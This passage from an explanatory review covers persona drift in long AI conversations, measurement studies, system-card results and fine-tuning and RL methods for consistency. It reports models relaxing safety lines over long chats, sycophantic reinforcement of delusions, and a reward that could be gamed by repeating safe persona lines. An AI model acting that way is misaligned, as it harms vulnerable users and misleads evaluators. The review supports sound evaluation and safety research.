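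Text from an unrelated coding session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced about the same gap. The models therefore seem to adopt a manner associated with coding work almost at once, rather than losing their persona gradually over hours. The fictional characters, by contrast, kept fading over dozens of turns. Length may still matter, because the gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.68 compared with a fresh chat but only about 0.17 compared with filler text. Much of the change from a fresh chat may therefore occur after any long text.

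Compaction, in which the software replaces older history with a summary, made little difference. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019), within the 0.08 margin the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible. In the session used to compare models, though, they took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 had drifted within the first 25 steps of the session, so they could have missed a brief reset.

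The measured size of the drift also depends on the judge. Over the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 with the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more closely on which models drift more, placing Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A count of phrases such as "I don't have" and "my favorite", which needs no judge, also showed a change in the main session. Newer models added in September 2026 had gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

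### Whether stating a preference is a fault

One answer that scored 0 recommended Python because "the feedback loop is instant". Another scored only 1, although it chose Python for practical reasons related to the user's project. A programmer might well prefer either answer to a disclaimer followed by a list of languages.

The models' answers about their identity and simple facts changed little. Six models that drifted had an average gap of 0.61 on the coding questions but only 0.09 on questions about identity, such as whether the model is a person. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models had no gap.

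One of the five coding questions is whether the model has ever debugged a really frustrating problem. The transcript gives some basis for answering "yes" after a long debugging session, but not after filler. In a check on Sonnet 4.5 without the instruction to set the task aside, this question had a gap of 3.00, the full length of the scale, and accounted for just over half of the average gap of 1.18. At least part of the measured drift may therefore be a reasonable response to different evidence.

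Other answers are harder to defend. A model that claims to be tired, or to be the user's friend, could mislead someone about what it is. But an opinion about Python and a claim about feelings count as the same kind of fault under this grading, so a company that wants its model to have opinions would need a different scale.

The result also differs from *The Assistant Axis*, which found little drift in coding conversations, but the two studies measure different things. When *ContextEcho* pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of that axis, the model's answers did not recover on the *ContextEcho* scale.

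### What a reminder restores

The researchers also tried a reminder of about 78 tokens. In it, they told the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and showed it how to reply with a single command. With the reminder, Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91, close to the maximum. The effect lasted at least 100 messages, whereas the effect of restating the session's goal faded.

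This gain is less impressive when compared with the placebo controls, which had the same form as the reminder but asked for unit conversions, short headings or numbered lists, without mentioning persona. Scores with these placebos ranged from 1.90 to 2.16, so they produced between a quarter and almost half of the gain.

The rest of the gain doesn't clearly show a restored persona either. The reminder told the model to deny having preferences, and the judge scored such denials highly. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler but 2.77 with the reminder, so the reminder made it reserved in a way it had not been before. The researchers describe the effect as a general reset, not a specific cure for drift.

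The persona content showed no benefit for output formats. Sonnet 5 followed four strict formats, such as a table with an exact header, in 82.1% of cases without help, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. Both gains had mostly disappeared 100 messages later.

### Better tool calls and broken formats

To test whether the persona scores predict practical failures, the researchers asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Across three sessions, the models followed this instruction less often after real history than after filler. The difference ranged from 18 percentage points for Opus 4.1 to 53 for Haiku 4.5. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote much longer replies.

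Persona drift can't be the whole cause, because Opus 4.1 broke the format more often without having drifted on the persona questions. Its replies in the main session were typically almost eight times as long as after filler, the largest increase of the four models. Haiku 4.5, which had drifted most, had the smallest increase. Sonnet 4.6 did not have this problem when the instruction specified the exact output, such as one word or a fixed piece of JSON. Newer models often scored near the maximum on strict formats.

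The same history helped when the model continued the coding task. At 25 points in the session, the researchers compared the model's next tool call (its instruction to other software) with the one in the recording. The model was given either the session's recent history or an equally long history from an unrelated session with a GPT model. With the session's own history, the details of the call matched the recording better, by 0.15 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for Mistral Small and 0.22 for Kimi K2.6.

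These comparisons left out cases where either copy failed to produce a usable tool call. Counting those cases as zero shrank the gains, and only Kimi's remained statistically significant. For Sonnet 4.6, nearly all of the gain came from cases where the next step continued the same kind of task. The history probably helped because it contained the right file names and error messages, not because the model's manner had changed. Clearing the history to restore the original manner would also remove this information.

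### Safeguards in long chats

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

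The post is an admission that the problem exists, and it refers to people who used ChatGPT during acute crises, but it gives no figures for how often safeguards failed or after how many turns. It also doesn't establish what part ChatGPT's replies played in any particular case.

ChatGPT encouraged users to take breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI later began switching sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. After an update to GPT-5, the company reported more than 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder.

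OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress, because those signs can change what an ordinary question means. A separate model writes short safety notes, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations if a serious risk arises. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

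OpenAI gives no starting scores for these improvements, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the newer tests were probably harder than the earlier ones. The results suggest progress, but they don't show how often a long conversation still goes wrong.

### Long-conversation tests in system cards

Companies also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes how the company tests conversations in which a user gradually steers towards harm. Experts specify the user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

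Without a system prompt, the new model gave harmless replies to 94.7% of single harmful messages, compared with 97.1% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Its multi-turn results were comparable to Mythos 5's overall, but worse in three areas, including tracking and surveillance. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app improved both single-turn and multi-turn results. Reviewers who read the transcripts found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". They did not find this pervasive, but the card lists maintaining a judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

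The results in Anthropic's other 2026 cards are also mixed. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, with fewer failures on election integrity.

Earlier results show that single-turn and multi-turn scores can differ widely. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored much higher on the multi-turn scenarios, at 86%, but only slightly higher on the single messages, at 98.6%. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed chatbots that teenagers use for mental health support and also warned that "strong single-turn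 performance masks multi-turn failures".

Such a gap could appear even if safeguards don't weaken as a conversation goes on. If every reply had an independent 97.2% chance of being appropriate, only 57% of 20-turn conversations would contain only appropriate replies. The scenarios may also be harder than the single messages. To detect a decline, Anthropic would have to report failures turn by turn and compare the same request early and late in a conversation.

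### What recordings and simulations can each show

Real use exposes failures that nobody thought to test for, as it did with Bing's early users. It also involves the whole product around the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that it behaved very differently in the chat interface than through the API, which developers use for automated tests. In the interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, though it still did so to a substantial degree. Conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour also differed greatly in how that behaviour developed from turn to turn.

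People with simple questions leave once they have an answer, so long conversations contain more hard problems, dissatisfied users and people in distress. Someone who enjoys provoking a chatbot may keep talking to it longer. Researchers therefore can't tell from Bing's long conversations whether length, tone or the kind of user caused the strange replies. In a simulation, they can change one of these while keeping the others fixed, and repeat a dangerous conversation hundreds of times without putting anyone at risk.

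Some tests combine the two. *ContextEcho* uses real histories but adds its own questions at the end. Anthropic takes real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm and has a newer model continue them, to see whether it can correct a conversation that has already gone wrong. The model has to work with a real person's messages and with earlier replies it may not have written. Users submitted these conversations through a feedback button, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often conversations go wrong.

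## What supervised fine-tuning teaches about long conversations

The simplest way to train a model for long conversations is to collect good ones and have the model imitate them. In supervised fine-tuning on a dialogue, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next word of rₜ | s, u₁, r₁, …, uₜ, the words of rₜ so far).

Here s is the system prompt, uₜ is the user's message at turn t, and rₜ is the reference reply, which is the example's reply at that turn. The model assigns a probability p to the next word of the reference reply, and the sum runs over every word of every reference reply. The history includes the user's messages, but developers usually leave the words of those messages out of the sum.

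### What the loss rewards

Suppose the algebra tutor trains on a four-turn lesson by a teacher who never gives the answer. By turn 3, the student has reduced 3x + 7 = 22 to 3x = 15 and asks to just be told what x is. The teacher's reply begins "Nearly there" and asks what undoes multiplying by 3. On its own, the tutor would write "x = 5". The table gives invented probabilities for the first word of each reply.

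| Turn | Reference word | Word the model prefers | Probability of the reference word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What | What | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Good | Great | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 3 | Nearly | x | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss is the same at turns 2 and 3, although the model only prefers a synonym at turn 2 and is about to break the school's rule at turn 3. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference word, not on what the model would have written instead. A pirate chatbot that prefers "Hello" where the reference has "Ahoy" would also have a loss of 3.00 if it gave "Ahoy" the same probability. Training does make "x = 5" less likely, because raising the probability of "Nearly" lowers that of other words, but the correction is no stronger than the one that replaces "Great" with "Good". The rest of the reply adds little to the loss, because a question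 is easy to predict after "Nearly there".

During training, the model at turn 4 reads the teacher's third reply instead of its own. This is called teacher forcing, and *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that it keeps the model's own output out of the loss. The tutor gets no practice at a fourth turn that follows "x = 5", even if it is likely to write that in a real lesson. The mismatch between reference histories in training and the model's own histories in use is called exposure bias. Errors can then grow with the square of the task's length, an older result that *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) extends to dialogue.

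This matters little if the model almost never departs from the teacher, which is the case Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that with ordinary fine-tuning, "the model never learns to recover from failure". That follows if every reference reply is good, but the formula also allows bad replies in the history. A developer can leave a bad reply in the history, put a good one after it, and count only the good one towards the loss. Counting both would teach the model to make the mistake as well as to correct it.

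### Whose conversations the model learns from

Training data therefore differ in who wrote the history as well as in who wrote the reply:

| Data | Earlier replies in the history | Reply the model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | None | Usually by people or another model |
| Multi-turn, written by others | By people or other models | By people or other models |
| Built from the model's own conversations | By the model, possibly with its mistakes | A reply that a checker or developer has approved |

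Single-turn data can teach a tutor to ask questions, but they include no rule that the tutor must still follow at turn 20. Dialogues written by others can include such rules, though any lapses in them were not made by the model being trained. The quality of these dialogues also varies. *ReSURE* (2025) describes large collections that mix human and synthetic text, and proposes giving unreliable turns less weight during training.

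*DRIFT* (2026) includes an example of the third kind. A model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a short standard message saying so and tries again, for up to five turns. Fine-tuning then uses the conversations that end in a correct answer and trains the model only on the last reply. The model practises answering after as many as four of its own mistakes. However, the user has pointed out each mistake, whereas a student who has just been given a wrong solution is more likely to thank the model than to correct it.

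Such data also become outdated as the model improves, because it stops making some of the mistakes it made when the developer collected the conversations and may start making new ones.

### Dialogues written to stay on topic

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistentChat*, tried to improve the second kind of data. They had Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct write about 15,000 dialogues, typically of six to eight turns. Each follows one of nine patterns, such as problem solving, which moves from diagnosis to a better solution. Qwen first wrote all of the user's questions, then all of the replies in one pass, so it could see the later questions while writing the early replies. This keeps the dialogue coherent, but the trained model will have to reply without seeing later questions.

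They fine-tuned three base models on this dataset and, for comparison, on samples from ShareGPT, ChatAlpaca, UltraChat and LmsysChat. Two LLM judges then rated, from 1 to 10, how well replies fitted the conversation in fantasy role play and in chats where the model steers a user towards a film or song.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Weakest rival dataset | Best rival dataset | ConsistentChat |
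|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.36 | 6.09 | 7.10 | 7.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.87 | 5.48 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.42 | 5.50 | 6.34 | 6.65 |

The paper's headline result is a 20–30% improvement in consistency. That figure matches the gain over the weakest rival, LmsysChat, but the gain over the best rival is only 3–5%. One of the judges was the model that wrote the dialogues. With the other judge alone, ConsistentChat still comes first for all three base models, by 2–4%. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.63, higher than the ConsistentChat version.

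More importantly for drift, the judges rated replies to reference histories. Chen and colleagues chose this so that a poor reply would not affect later ones, which makes the ratings cleaner but also removes the way conversations go wrong. The result shows that fine-tuning helps a model continue a good conversation.

An earlier experiment in the paper suggests that the consistency of the training dialogues matters, though perhaps not for its own sake. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on ShareGPT dialogues that a judge had rated as highly consistent, on a random sample, and on inconsistent ones. The resulting models were rated 6.70, 6.55 and 5.33 for consistency, so avoiding the worst dialogues helped much more than selecting the best. But on MT-Eval, the model trained on the most consistent dialogues beat the one trained on inconsistent dialogues by 1.44 points in single-turn tests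 and 1.17 in multi-turn tests, so the inconsistent dialogues were probably just worse examples in general.

### Imitating people in real meetings

Real people's speech gives a model a more specific persona to learn. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) built transcripts of a Washington, DC appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council from public video recordings. They fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters to speak as individual judges, board members and councillors. Each example paired up to 1,024 tokens of discussion with the person's next contribution. In half of the set-ups, the transcripts also had tags showing what each contribution did, such as proposing a motion.

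The fine-tuned models then simulated whole meetings, speaking in turn. The same models also did this without fine-tuning, using only a detailed description of each person. Without tags, classifiers trained on the real transcripts accepted 51–58% of the fine-tuned models' contributions as speech by the person portrayed, compared with 26–38% for the models that had only the description. Even with no system prompt, the fine-tuned models had about as many contributions accepted as the models without fine-tuning had with the full prompt, so the fine-tuned models had learned part of the persona.

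To measure drift, Merrill and Srivastava used another classifier to predict who was speaking and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting. Fine-tuning cut the average absolute change in accuracy from 0.128 to 0.080, and the change was smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. If fine-tuning had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 12 would favour it about 12% of the time.

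The average depends heavily on the court hearings. Without fine-tuning, accuracy in the hearings fell by 0.30 to 0.45 for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-2.5-72B, with and without tags. With fine-tuning, it changed by 0.03 to 0.16. In the other 14 comparisons, the published figures imply that the average change rose slightly with fine-tuning, from about 0.058 to 0.072. Fine-tuning seems to have prevented some severe drift but made little difference where the personas were already stable. It also did not clearly reduce drift in the share of contributions that the first classifiers accepted.

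Some of the remaining drift was an improvement, because fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava attribute this to the training examples, which included earlier discussion, whereas a simulated meeting starts with none. A measure that counts change in either direction scores this improvement as a fault.

Although the simulated meetings were long, the models read only the latest 1,024 tokens of the history, as in training. The models playing Lestat and Gaston had to read more than ten times as much by the end of their dialogues. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can instil a persona, but weaker evidence that the persona would last through a hundred turns of accumulated text.

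### Learning from its own single-message answers

The strongest result for supervised training comes from a task without a persona. *Found in Conversation* uses Laban and colleagues' method of splitting problems into pieces. Since a model can often solve the same problem in one message, its single-message behaviour can serve as the teacher. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o splits grade-school maths problems into three to eight pieces.
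2. GPT-4o-mini writes replies for the turns where information is missing. Early ones simply wait for more, and some later ones ask for a particular missing fact.
3. For the final turn, the model being trained answers the single-message version ten times. The correct answers become the reference replies, with a textbook solution as a fallback.
4. The model trains on these dialogues with the ordinary loss.
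5. In a second stage, the model goes through the split problems again and writes the intermediate replies itself. At the last turn, training moves its word probabilities towards those of the original model reading the same problem in one message.

The last step is called self-distillation, because teacher and student are versions of the same model. Both read an answer that the original model wrote to the single-message version. At each word of that answer, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions,

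D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next word and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is zero when they agree. The ordinary loss looks at the probability of one reference word, whereas this one compares the probabilities of every possible next word.

The training data are therefore only partly on-policy. In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini writes the intermediate replies, and the original version of the model being trained writes the final answers. In the second, the model being trained writes the replies in the history, but the original version still writes the final answers. GPT-4o-mini is not essential, since Llama 3.1 8B reached a final accuracy of 70.1% when it wrote its own intermediate replies for the first stage, compared with 71.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

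The table shows accuracy on the maths problems before and after both stages. The last column shows the share of the original gap between single-message and multi-message accuracy that training recovered.

| Model | One message, before | Several messages, before | Several messages, after | One message, after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 100% |
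| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 75% |

The smallest model's recovery came with a 7.6-point drop in single-message accuracy. The test had only 103 problems and the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The larger models lost at most 4.4 points. In contrast, simply instructing models to wait until they had all the facts lowered accuracy for the three smallest and raised it by about seven points for the other two.

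The method also helped with database queries and commands to other software, after a short round of fine-tuning on 45 to 201 examples from each task. Phi-4's score on command tasks split across messages rose from 29.9% to 89.0%, above the 67.3% it had scored with a single message. Part of that gain must come from learning the required format, which the original model often got wrong. No comparison used the short round alone, so the results don't show how much the maths training contributed.

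### Whether only reinforcement learning can help

One argument for reinforcement learning is that the model trains on its own conversations. *Found in Conversation* shows that a model can also do this without a reward. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy on split problems from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding self-distillation raised it to 60.0% when the replies in the history were prewritten, and to 71.7% when the model wrote them itself.

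So closing this gap does not require reinforcement learning, at least for problems like these. But ordinary fine-tuning closed only about 41% of it. The largest single gain came from changing who wrote the history, as imitation learning theory predicts.

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to personas. The student is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads a character summary of about 100 tokens and writes its side of dialogues of up to 40 turns. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that reads a profile of about 2,000 tokens, with the character's history, knowledge and way of speaking. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word it wrote towards the teacher's. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score for consistency with the profile fell from 82.0 at 10 turns to 60.0 at 60 turns, but after this method it fell only from 88.2 to 83.0.

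The comparison put the ordinary fine-tuned model at a disadvantage, because it had trained with full profiles but was tested with only the summary. On a separate test with full profiles, it scored 4.23 out of 5 and the self-distilled model scored 4.08. With summaries, it scored 3.00 and the self-distilled model scored 3.51. Some of its 22-point fall may therefore come from questions about facts missing from the summary, which are more likely to come up in a longer conversation.

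In a more controlled comparison that changed only the source of the dialogues, replacing the student's own dialogues with ones from elsewhere lowered the summary score from 3.51 to 3.29, the largest drop from removing any one component. Removing the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which Xu and colleagues had kept in the method, lowered the score to 3.38 and made the writing repetitive. Imitating good examples was therefore still useful, though not enough alone. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

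Both methods depend on the model already doing the task well when the information is in one message or in a fuller profile. For the algebra tutor, the teacher might be the same model reading the school's rule directly above the student's latest question, with no old solutions in between. If it still gave the answer away, self-distillation would not help.

### Length, unfamiliar personas and recovery

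Most of this training uses short conversations. *ConsistentChat*'s dialogues have six to eight turns, and *Found in Conversation* uses problems with at most eight pieces. Xu and colleagues trained on up to 40 turns and tested up to 60, but they report that every method they tried deteriorated faster beyond 60 turns. They attribute this to the limited context window, although in other studies personas weakened long before the window was full.

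It is less clear whether a steadier persona carries over to new characters. Merrill and Srivastava simulated people whose speech the models had trained on, so their results don't test this. *PersonaArena* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 1,228 examples raised its role-play scores by about 22% on average in scenarios with unseen personas. For Xu and colleagues' self-distilled model, scores dropped by only 0.08 points out of 5 on unseen characters from familiar genres and by 0.20 on those from new genres. These scores measure how well a model plays a new character overall and don't show whether it can sustain that character for 60 turns.

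The largest gap in the evidence is whether models can recover after a lapse. The models in *Found in Conversation* learned to wait instead of guessing, so they had fewer mistakes to recover from. When simulated users gave false figures and later corrected them, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 69.5% of problems, compared with 71.0% without the false figures. This shows that it could handle the user's errors, but not necessarily its own. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to filter out badly out-of-character dialogues before training, which removed 28% of all the dialogues. The filter slightly improved the scores, but it also removed many of the histories from which a model could have learned to return to character.

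Helping a model recover after a lapse could matter more than making the first lapse less likely. For the tutor whose risk jumps from 2% to 30% after its first lapse, halving the initial risk would still leave about 3.5 lapses on average in a 50-turn lesson, while keeping the risk at 2% after a lapse would leave one.

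## Multi-turn reinforcement learning and how it compares

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a tutor to recover from a lapse only if someone supplies examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on conversations it generates itself, so it can learn to recover if it sometimes does so by chance and those conversations score higher.

The usual version trains on one reply at a time and tries to maximise

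E[R(h, r)],

where h is a history from a fixed collection, r is the model's reply, R is the score, and E is the average over many replies. Training on whole sessions tries to maximise

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T],

where R₁ to R_T are the scores for turns 1 to T, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later scores count. In this sum, a reply can gain or lose value through what it leads to.

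### Dividing the credit

To learn from a session's total score, the training method has to estimate how much each reply contributed to it. This problem is called credit assignment. Take the algebra tutor whose risk of a lapse is 2% until its first lapse and 30% afterwards, and give each reply 1 point if it keeps the school's rule. In a four-turn lesson, the tutor keeps the rule, breaks it twice, and then keeps it again. With γ = 1, the credit for a reply is its own score plus the change in the points the tutor can expect from the rest of the lesson:

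| Turn | Rule kept? | Score | Expected points before the reply | Expected later points after it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 3.887 | 2.923 | +0.036 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 2.923 | 1.400 | −1.523 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 1.400 | 0.700 | −0.700 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 0.700 | 0 | +0.300 |

The two lapses are equally bad when each reply is scored on its own. Over the whole session, the first lowers the total score more than twice as much as the second because it also makes later lapses more likely. The return to the rule at turn 4 gets about eight times as much credit as the routine question at turn 1. In a 50-turn lesson, a first lapse at turn 20 would lower the score by one point at that turn and about 6.4 points over later turns.

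In practice nobody knows the expected points, so some methods train a second model, called a value function, to predict them. Others try several replies from the same point in the conversation and compare the outcomes. If a 50-turn lesson is scored only as a pass or fail at the end, one lapse counts against all 50 replies, including the 49 good ones, and it takes many lessons to identify the bad one.

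### Early work on personas and whole conversations

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that supervised learning never penalizes a contradiction. They scored about 42,000 existing replies +1 or −1, using human labels for whether each reply fit or contradicted a persona. Their method is offline, so the model writes nothing during training. They started from the sum of scores over a session, but in practice each training example carried a score for one reply.

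Before this training, BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot with 3 billion parameters, ranked a contradictory reply first among the candidates 30.6% of the time. Afterwards, it did so about 20% of the time. With an online method from earlier work, in which the model does write new replies during training, the figure was 31.2%.

The training also lowered the quality of conversation in one version. People who chatted with it rated its quality at 2.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the original, although they rated its consistency higher, at 4.30 compared with 3.67. Several complained that it ignored what they had just written and talked about its persona instead. Another version, trained with a different weighting of the good examples, scored 3.97 for consistency and 3.33 for quality.

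In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained models on preferences between complete conversations instead of single replies, using a value function to turn each preference into a training signal for individual replies. They compared whole conversations because a rater can't tell whether a chatbot was right to ask for more details instead of answering without reading what followed. A model they trained this way to teach a simulated student did better than models trained on comparisons of single replies. In a car-selling game with a known score, learning only from preferences worked about as well as learning from the score.

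### Three consistency scores and one conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to persona drift directly. They trained the simulated person in a conversation (a chat partner, a student or a patient) and left the other speaker unchanged. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied three scores, of which the first two were described earlier in words:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

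line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and i < t

question-and-answer = (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ).

J is 1 if the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if not. P is the prompt with the persona, and r₁ to r_T are the simulated person's replies. For the last score, the judge writes K = 5 multiple-choice questions about the persona. aₖ is the correct answer to question k, and âₜₖ is the model's answer after turn t.

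One of their sample conversations shows how the scores can conflict. The model plays Ethan, who grew up in a small town in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery.

| Ethan's reply | Verdict against the persona |
|---|---|
| He comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity | Contradicts |
| He once climbed down a cliff to reach an injured hiker | Contradicts |
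| A mentor brought him to the charity, which promotes conservation | Fits |
| The charity struggles to reach underserved communities | Fits |
| Those communities have a deep connection with the land | Fits |

The prompt-to-line score is 3/5, or 0.6. No reply clearly contradicts an earlier one, so the line-to-line score should be 4/4. If Ethan gave the wrong home region after every turn but answered the other four questions correctly, his question-and-answer score would be 20/25, or 0.8.

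The last three replies continue the invented career, but they pass because the judge scores each line without seeing the rest of the conversation. The false replies also agree with each other, which keeps line-to-line consistency high. In open conversation, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.992 on line-to-line consistency and 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency. The gap was much smaller when the same model played a patient, with scores of 0.681 and 0.657.

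### How much the training helped

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Their main method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model. They compared it with SFT and with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), an offline method that learns from existing replies labelled good or bad. The table gives prompt-to-line scores in new conversations.

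| Role | Before training | SFT | KTO | PPO | Reported gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The gains are relative to the score before training. In points out of 100, they are 36, 17 and 25. By these scores, the share of inconsistent lines fell by 95%, 97% and 72%. The abstract gives a lower figure, a reduction in inconsistency of more than 55%.

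SFT did as well as PPO for the chat partner. PPO was clearly better in the other two roles, where SFT had poor examples to copy. For each role, SFT used about 39,000 lines of dialogue generated by the original Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, apparently without removing inconsistent lines. As chat partners, Gemma and Mistral scored 0.871 and 0.955, well above Llama, so Llama could improve by copying them. As students, they scored 0.511 and 0.728, below Llama's 0.824.

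Data quality can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma and Mistral were slightly or much better patients than Llama, and SFT still lowered Llama's score in that role. But a fairer test would have included SFT on only the lines that passed the judge. PPO and KTO also started from the SFT model, so they had more training in total.

It is also unclear which model was trained, because the main text lists Llama 3.1 8B and the appendix lists Llama 3 8B. If the appendix is right, part of the difference between the trained and untrained models could come from the different Llama versions rather than the training.

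### Results by length

The patient role shows the clearest decline over longer conversations:

| Lines in the conversation | Before training | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
| 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
| 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

The patient speaks half of the lines, so the longest conversations contain 30 of its replies. Each score is an average over the whole conversation, which understates how inconsistent the later replies are. If the first 20 replies of the longest conversations were as consistent as those in the 40-line ones, the last ten would average about 0.44 before training and 0.86 after PPO.

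Abdulhai and colleagues write that consistency after PPO stays stable or improves as conversations get longer, but in the patient role it fell by 8 points, compared with 17 for the untrained model. Each figure seems to come from only ten conversations, so a fall of 8 points could be due to chance. In the other roles, consistency after PPO stayed at 0.97 or above at every length.

They also write that SFT gets worse in longer conversations, but this is true only of patients. The chat partner's score after SFT stayed between 0.97 and 1, while the student's rose and then fell. Even the untrained model improved as a chat partner, from 0.488 over 10 lines to 0.714 over 60.

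In the patient role, larger models without extra training scored far below the trained 8-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.639 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.459.

### One judge for the reward and the test

The same judge scored the replies during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this judge accepts. A second judge would have helped rule that out.

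Abdulhai and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's, but the agreement figures in their text and tables differ. Average kappa between the judge and people is 0.400 in the text and 0.552 in the tables. Among the people themselves, it is 0.063 in the text and 0.303 in the tables. In both versions the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other, but the low agreement among people means there is no firm standard to check the judge against. People rated 30 lines from the trained models, but the tables don't report those ratings separately.

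The sample conversations include some odd verdicts. One student's persona is to connect ideas across history, art and science. The judge approves all five of the student's lines in its explanations, but three of the explanations end in "YES", which in this prompt means the line contradicts the persona. The lesson therefore scores 0.4, although the judge's reasoning supports a score of 1. A patient with imposter syndrome loses a point for feeling that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down, which seems entirely in character.

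A dull conversation can also get a high score. A simulated social-work student named Anaís scores 1.0 with five replies that mostly repeat that food brings people together. Training on this reward could teach a model to keep mentioning safe parts of its persona, much as BlenderBot did.

The PPO model shows little sign of general damage. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of single replies to instructions, its length-adjusted win rate was 22.5%, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per role on other qualities, and the patients got only 40% for adaptivity and 50% for coherence. Without ratings for the untrained model, we can't tell whether PPO caused these low scores.

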